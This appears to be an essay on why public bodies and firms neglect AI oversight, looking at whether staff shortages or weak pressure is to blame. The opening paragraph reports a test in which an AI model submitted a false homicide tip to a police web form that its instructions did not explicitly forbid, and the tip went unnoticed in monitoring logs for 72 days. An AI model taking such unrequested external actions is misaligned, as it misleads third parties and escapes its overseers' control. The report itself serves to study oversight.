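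Technical expertise doesn't guarantee quick detection either. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported unintended actions by its models. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how, on 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip. Its instructions prohibited destructive submissions but did not rule out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The logs had contained the evidence from the first day, and few organisations understand these models better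 than Anthropic does. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable, but they hadn't noticed the tip either, because it had gone to spam. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Who has to act on a warning

In the 2024 hospital survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one person or body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Two-thirds had a special committee, 60% named heads of department and 41% named IT staff. The survey didn't cover which of them could switch a model off. Chang and colleagues compare this shared accountability with that in banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check the same models. Having several groups check a model can catch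 more faults, but each group may assume that another is dealing with a warning.

The benefits office should require the person with authority to switch off the flagging software to respond to every serious warning about it. That person shouldn't be the manager whose savings target depends on the flags. The office should also decide in advance which events require a response, such as three successful appeals on the same ground in a month. Otherwise people will argue about whether a warning is serious while the software keeps running.

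A public record of unanswered warnings already exists for US federal agencies. In December 2023, GAO recommended that the Department of Veterans Affairs correct missing and wrong entries in its AI inventory. Harris (2025), in *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges*, told Congress that the department still hadn't done so in September 2025. Meanwhile, its reported uses of AI grew from 40 to 229 in a single year. GAO couldn't force the department to act, but anyone can see when it received the warning and that it had not acted 21 months later.

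An institution could keep the same kind of record for its own systems. The invented entry below describes a fault in which an employer starts sending earnings to the benefits office in a new format.

| What the record should state | Example |
|---|---|
| When the fault began | 3 March |
| First warning, and from whom | 10 March, a phone call from a claimant |
| When it reached someone who could stop the software | 2 April |
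| Decision, reason and name | 4 April, the head of service suspended flags for this employer's workers |
| Earlier decisions reopened | 31 claims, of which 22 changed |
| Check on the repair | 100 of the employer's workers' claims in May, no errors |

The record shows that the office had its warning within a week but took more than three weeks, from 10 March to 2 April, to get it from the person who answered the phone to the person who could act. Training the handlers or buying better monitoring software wouldn't have shortened that delay. If the head of service had decided to leave the software running, the record would need to give the reason, and someone outside the team would need to read it. A similar entry for Robodebt would have shown a tribunal ruling in March 2017 and no decision to stop for more than two and a half years afterward.

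The number of claims reopened matters because a repair usually helps only future claimants. By the rule of three, 100 clean files in the final check are still consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, so the office should check this employer's workers again in the summer.

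## Is the obstacle a lack of staff or a lack of pressure?

The benefits office's invented record doesn't explain why news of a phone call took more than three weeks to reach the head of service. The person who answered may have had forty other calls that day and no time to write this one up. Or the staff may have known that they would be asked about the backlog every Monday but never about an unanswered warning.

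If the obstacle is a lack of staff, funding the two and two-thirds extra posts needed for the review measures should remove it. Staff would then read files properly and refuse fewer honest claimants. If the obstacle is a lack of pressure, the extra posts would change little, because the manager would use them to clear the backlog.

The duties an institution neglects also help show which obstacle it faces. An office that is only short of staff should still do the duties that take little work, such as deciding who may switch the software off, and neglect those that take a lot, such as testing. An office under no pressure will tend to neglect both, then hurry when a deadline or an audit approaches. The US federal government is a useful case because it cut its workforce sharply in 2025, a year before its duties on high-impact AI fell due.

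### The Pentagon's vacant posts

In 2022 the US Department of Defense listed 64 pieces of work required for "Responsible AI", its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, and assigned each to a part of the department. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, Congress's audit office, a central AI office writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out with staff they find themselves.

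In 2023, the department authorised ten posts for the central office's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The division had filled three of them by February 2026, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 pieces of work were unfinished.

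The staff shortage was partly the result of decisions by the department's leaders. In February 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, froze civilian hiring and allowed exceptions only with his approval. The department eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts that year, roughly a tenth of the total, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Exempting seven AI posts would not have noticeably changed that figure. Either nobody asked for an exemption, or those who could grant one didn't think the posts were important enough.

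Some delays also began before the freeze. In February 2022 the deputy secretary ordered officials to write the department's AI policy, and the DoD Inspector General found it still in draft in June 2024. A lack of money may already have been part of the problem. GAO recommended that the department work out who belongs to its AI workforce, and the department replied in 2024 that it would need more funding to do so fully. Until it does, it can't say with much confidence how short of AI staff it is.

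The problems of the Responsible AI Working Council, the main forum where the services and agencies share what they have learned about overseeing AI, are harder to explain by a lack of staff. The council stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny reports that during the gap the Air Force was building its own governance structure and had trouble finding out what other parts of the department did. The council has existed since May 2021 and still has no charter that sets out its responsibilities or how often it meets, though a few people could write one in a week.

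The department was under pressure throughout, but mostly to move faster. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" force and set new timelines for developing AI. A manager who read it would have known that a late AI project would cause trouble, and could reasonably have guessed that it was safe to delay a charter.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, asking each about one use of AI. Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to. But three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after launch, four said they had not identified operational risks, and four said none of their system's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. This pattern fits the theory of paper compliance, since creating a committee is easier than measuring a system's errors.

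GAO warns that ten cases can't represent the department, which reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026 and probably has more. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 7% to 65%. The survey is good evidence that such gaps exist in the Pentagon, but very weak evidence of how common they are.

### The tax agency before and after the cuts

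At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, auditors examined both staff losses and the quality of the paperwork. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate audit from March, counted 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, compared with the ten the agency had reported in August 2022. Part of the increase comes from better counting, since some 43 uses had begun before August 2022 but were not added to the agency's internal list until 2023 or later. A tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems took from November 2022 to June 2025 to be listed.

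Then many of the people who understood these tools left. The unit for research and analytics, which also compiles the list, told GAO it had lost 63 employees who worked full-time or part-time on AI. The procurement office lost 40% of its staff, and the chief technology officer suspended ten of eleven projects after half the team left, according to The Washington Times (2026). The agency had no plan to replace the missing skills and had not worked out which ones it needed.

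Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*, reports that the IRS's total headcount is still in line with its historical level, but that many of those who left were experienced. An agency can therefore have enough people and still lack anyone who can test a model.

The agency's written policy assumes that such people exist. Under the manual that the IRS (2026) issued in February, a use of AI passes through several stages:

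1. A senior manager in the business unit decides whether the use is high-impact.
2. If the manager wants to exempt a use that belongs to a category presumed to be high-impact, a team of specialists from several units reviews the reasons.
3. A board, with the chief data officer as co-chair, makes the final decision on the exemption.
4. For high-impact uses, the specialists check independently whether the team has followed the minimum practices.
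5. The manager then accepts the risk by name, and the agency records it in its list.

On paper, this system is stronger than many in the federal government, because a manager acting alone can't exempt a tool presumed to be high-impact. It also needs a lot of expert time at steps 2 and 4.

Seven months later, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined how the policy worked for high-impact models. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that only one of five cases had documents describing how staff had tested it. Managers said they had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks. The IRS promised that by November 2026, seven months after the government's deadline, it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact uses already in operation.

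The managers' answer fits either a lack of staff or a lack of pressure. A unit that has lost 63 people will drop its record-keeping before its projects, but so will a fully staffed unit if nobody asks to see the records. The dates help show which explanation is right. The IRS was already failing to list its AI in 2022 and 2023, shortly after Congress had approved about $79 billion in extra funding for it, most of which Congress later took back. Officials told GAO that the rules on what to list kept changing and that it took time to tell everyone about them. The cuts of 2025 can't have caused those problems, which are faults of management and attention.

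Funding for AI also continued after the cuts. The research unit estimated that it spent over $28 million on AI in the 2025 financial year and would spend another $32 million in 2026. Some of that money could presumably have paid for testing and writing up the results.

The missing impact assessments are better evidence for a lack of staff. Listing a tool takes an hour, but assessing one properly requires somebody who understands the model, the data and the tax rules. The IRS had just lost many such people. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, the first of which is to identify the skills it needs. GAO listed them all as open and expected the agency's progress report in the autumn of 2026.

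### One deadline, many agencies

The White House put every federal agency under the same formal pressure by giving them all until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the position of 15 by name.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position after the deadline |
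|---|---|---|
| Labor | 1 | Said it had met every requirement and had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | 90 in operation | Published an entry for each practice; retired four other uses or moved them back to development |
| NASA | 1 | Said it had complied, but its own list showed monitoring rules unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | 2 | Had met some requirements; gave no information on appeals; retired a third use |
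| Environmental Protection | 1 in operation | Had not met every requirement; reclassified a records system as not high-impact |
| Energy | None left of 2 in operation | Reclassified both, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant |
| General Services | Unknown | Did not sort its uses by risk; said it had not had to end any |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | None identified | Had nothing to report |
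| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Not updated | Published no update and did not reply |

The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs and the State Department withdrew five uses between them, and Labor says it paused or stopped any that fell short. Agencies also removed the label from three uses. That may have been correct, or it may have been an easier alternative to complying, as some of Homeland Security's reclassifications appear to have been. The Small Business Administration submitted a blank return, which its inspector general considered wrong because the agency was already running its fraud pilot.

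In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) argues that capacity is the main problem. Agencies now have to design their own procedures for AI, so the results depend on whom they employ. Some chief AI officers have their own staff and technical training, while others hold the post temporarily or alongside an unrelated job. Langevin expects small agencies to struggle most, and cites the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, which was still developing its waiver procedures.

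The April results don't follow that order very well. Veterans Affairs had told GAO that it had difficulty hiring AI staff, finding the budget and complying with federal policy, yet it published entries for 90 high-impact uses. NASA, which employs many engineers, had one high-impact use and hadn't finished with it. Homeland Security is among Langevin's examples of agencies with more developed governance, but it published nothing until July. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, which excuses some of the delay, though the department had known the deadline for a year.

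The work wasn't new, either. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out to FedScoop that the previous administration had set similar requirements in March 2024, so agencies had had two years to work on them. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify that agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of the actions federal AI rules required of them. The gap between duty and practice was therefore large well before the job cuts. This doesn't rule out the staffing explanation, because agencies may have been short of AI skills in 2023 as well.

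A completed entry is also weak evidence of oversight. Veterans Affairs filled in nine fields for each of 90 uses, and a small team could write those 810 short answers in a few weeks without testing anything.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Private employers provide a different test, because many can easily afford to comply. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks applicants for jobs. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. The employer must publish a summary on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

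For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for audit summaries and notices to applicants. The students found audit summaries from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. City rules apply it only to tools that outweigh the other factors in a decision or can overrule a person's judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that posts nothing may use no such software, may have concluded that its recruiters make the decisions, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Still, a staff shortage is unlikely to be the reason a large company hasn't put a link on its website.

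Enforcement was weak too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and the New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that it had received two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right office. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

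Few applicants complain because few know how software rated them, as with the Home Office's visa tool. Penalties start at $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 for each day of illegal use, which could come to almost $550,000 a year. But if an employer thinks the chance of a fine is one in a thousand, the expected fine is about $550 a year, much less than an audit costs.

New York City applied hardly any legal pressure, so its experience doesn't show that such pressure fails. The city also had a staffing problem. The comptroller's auditors found possible violations that the department had missed in the same material, and they faulted it for not using the expertise of the city's technology office. A regulator that lacks skilled people can't put much pressure on employers, so even an employer with plenty of money can safely do nothing.

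### How banks learned to challenge their models

American banks have had both trained staff and outside pressure for longer than almost any other institution that uses predictive models. In April 2011, after many models had failed in the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which regulates national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that informed people who did not build a model examine it critically and can get it changed.

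The guidance said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Most people who ask for more staff have competence in mind. Incentives come from keeping validators separate from developers and not tying their pay to how many models they approve. Influence means that managers have to listen when a validator objects. An office that hires a statistician but lets the team leader ignore her has added only competence.

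In a typical large bank, the developer documents the model and hands it to a validation team that reports to a different boss. The validators question its assumptions, test it on data the developer didn't use, and later compare its predictions with what happened. They can approve it, limit its use or reject it, and they record each fault with a deadline for fixing it. Internal auditors then check whether the validators did their job.

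Government examiners, some of whom work permanently at the largest banks, read the validation files too. If they find weaknesses, they can issue a formal demand that the board must answer. In March 2014 the Federal Reserve blocked Citigroup's plan to raise its dividend and buy back more shares, partly because the bank couldn't project losses across its global business in a crisis well enough. Supervisors had already warned the bank about some of these weaknesses. The decision gave bank executives a strong reason to care whether someone had checked their models properly.

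Model validation at banks has failed badly at least once. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its London office. The bank's own inquiry reported in 2013 that validators had approved a new risk model in January 2012 although they knew it ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the trades look much safer than they were. The business unit had pressed for quick approval, and according to the inquiry this may have made the validators readier to overlook the flaws. The validators were competent enough to see the problem but had too little influence to insist on a repair. American and British regulators later fined the bank about $920 million, a penalty that no benefits office has ever faced.

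All this checking takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a bank has 400 models, validates each every two years and spends 300 hours on each validation. That comes to 60,000 hours a year, or about 35 full-time experts, before counting the developers' time or the delay to new models. Small banks felt the burden too. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year, which suggests that some banks or examiners had read it that way. At 300 hours, validating the benefits office's one model would take slightly less time than a month of the extra review measures.

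On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, which still requires expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. But it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or run unsafe risks.

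The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. For now, the best-established method of checking models doesn't formally cover the kind of AI that is spreading fastest, and banks must rely on their general risk management instead. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, announced a plan to ask banks how they use these systems.

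Public bodies can't get the banks' results just by copying their procedures. A bank that lends on a bad model sees the defaults and loses its own money, so it has a reason to find the fault even without an examiner. But the guidance defines model risk as the danger of adverse financial consequences, and wrongly turning away a borrower costs the bank little that anyone will notice. Most claimants at a benefits office are in that borrower's position. To get effective challenge, the office would have to count wrong refusals as losses, and someone outside would have to hold its managers to that.

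### Telling the two apart

In most of these cases, staffing and pressure affect each other. The Pentagon's shortage is partly a result of weak pressure, since its leaders decided which posts to leave empty. In New York, pressure on employers was weak partly because the department was short of expertise. When an official says nobody is left to check AI, as one from the Agriculture Department said of computer security, that may be true without explaining why the department let those people go.

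The evidence favours lack of pressure as the reason institutions neglected duties that took almost no work. The council's missing charter, the tools the IRS forgot to list and the missing links on employers' websites would each have taken hours or days to put right. Lack of staff better explains why institutions that do respond to pressure often just fill in forms. They need skilled people to test a model or spend 48 minutes reading a file, and setting a deadline doesn't provide those people.

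A trial could check this judgment. A ministry with 40 benefits offices could randomly assign ten to get two more reviewers, ten to face unannounced outside inspections of their decisions, ten to get both and ten to get neither. After a year, it would measure the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch in each group, using planted errors and independent re-checks of real claims. The figures below are invented to show how the explanations differ.

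| What the offices get | Wrong flags caught if staff are the obstacle | If pressure is the obstacle | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Two more reviewers | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Inspections | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The ministry should also count mistaken overrides and record how the new reviewers spend their time. If managers move them to the backlog, the staff-only group will show no improvement, and the reason will be visible in the timesheets.

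Forty offices would be enough to find differences this large. If the standard deviation between offices is about 15 percentage points, comparing the 20 offices with extra staff to the 20 without would usually detect an effect of 13 points or more. Testing whether staff and inspections work only together is harder, because it means comparing one difference with another. The ministry would need about 125 offices to detect a combined effect of 15 points. Few countries have that many offices using the same software, although a national employment service might.

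A cheaper study could use existing records to check whether the federal bureaus that lost the most AI staff in 2025 were also the ones that missed the April deadline. But leaders who don't value oversight may both cut the staff and ignore the deadline, so staff losses and missed deadlines would go together even if staffing made no difference. A bureau whose AI team happened to include many people close to retirement probably lost more of them when the government encouraged staff to leave, whatever its leaders thought of oversight. Comparing such bureaus with those that had younger teams would come closer to isolating the effect of staffing. Researchers would have to use tests done and faults corrected as the outcome, since the number of completed fields in an inventory is a poor measure of either.

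The change in the banking rules is close to the opposite experiment, because in April 2026 regulators stopped criticising banks merely for not following the guidance, while the large banks still had their validators. The change in pressure was only partial, since the guidance had never had the force of law. But if banks cut their validation teams over the next few years while the number of models grows, pressure from examiners was probably a large part of why they validated models. If the teams stay the same size and still reject models, either validation has become a habit or the banks find that it saves them money. Regulators would need to count validators, completed validations and rejected models soon, before the banks have had time to make changes.
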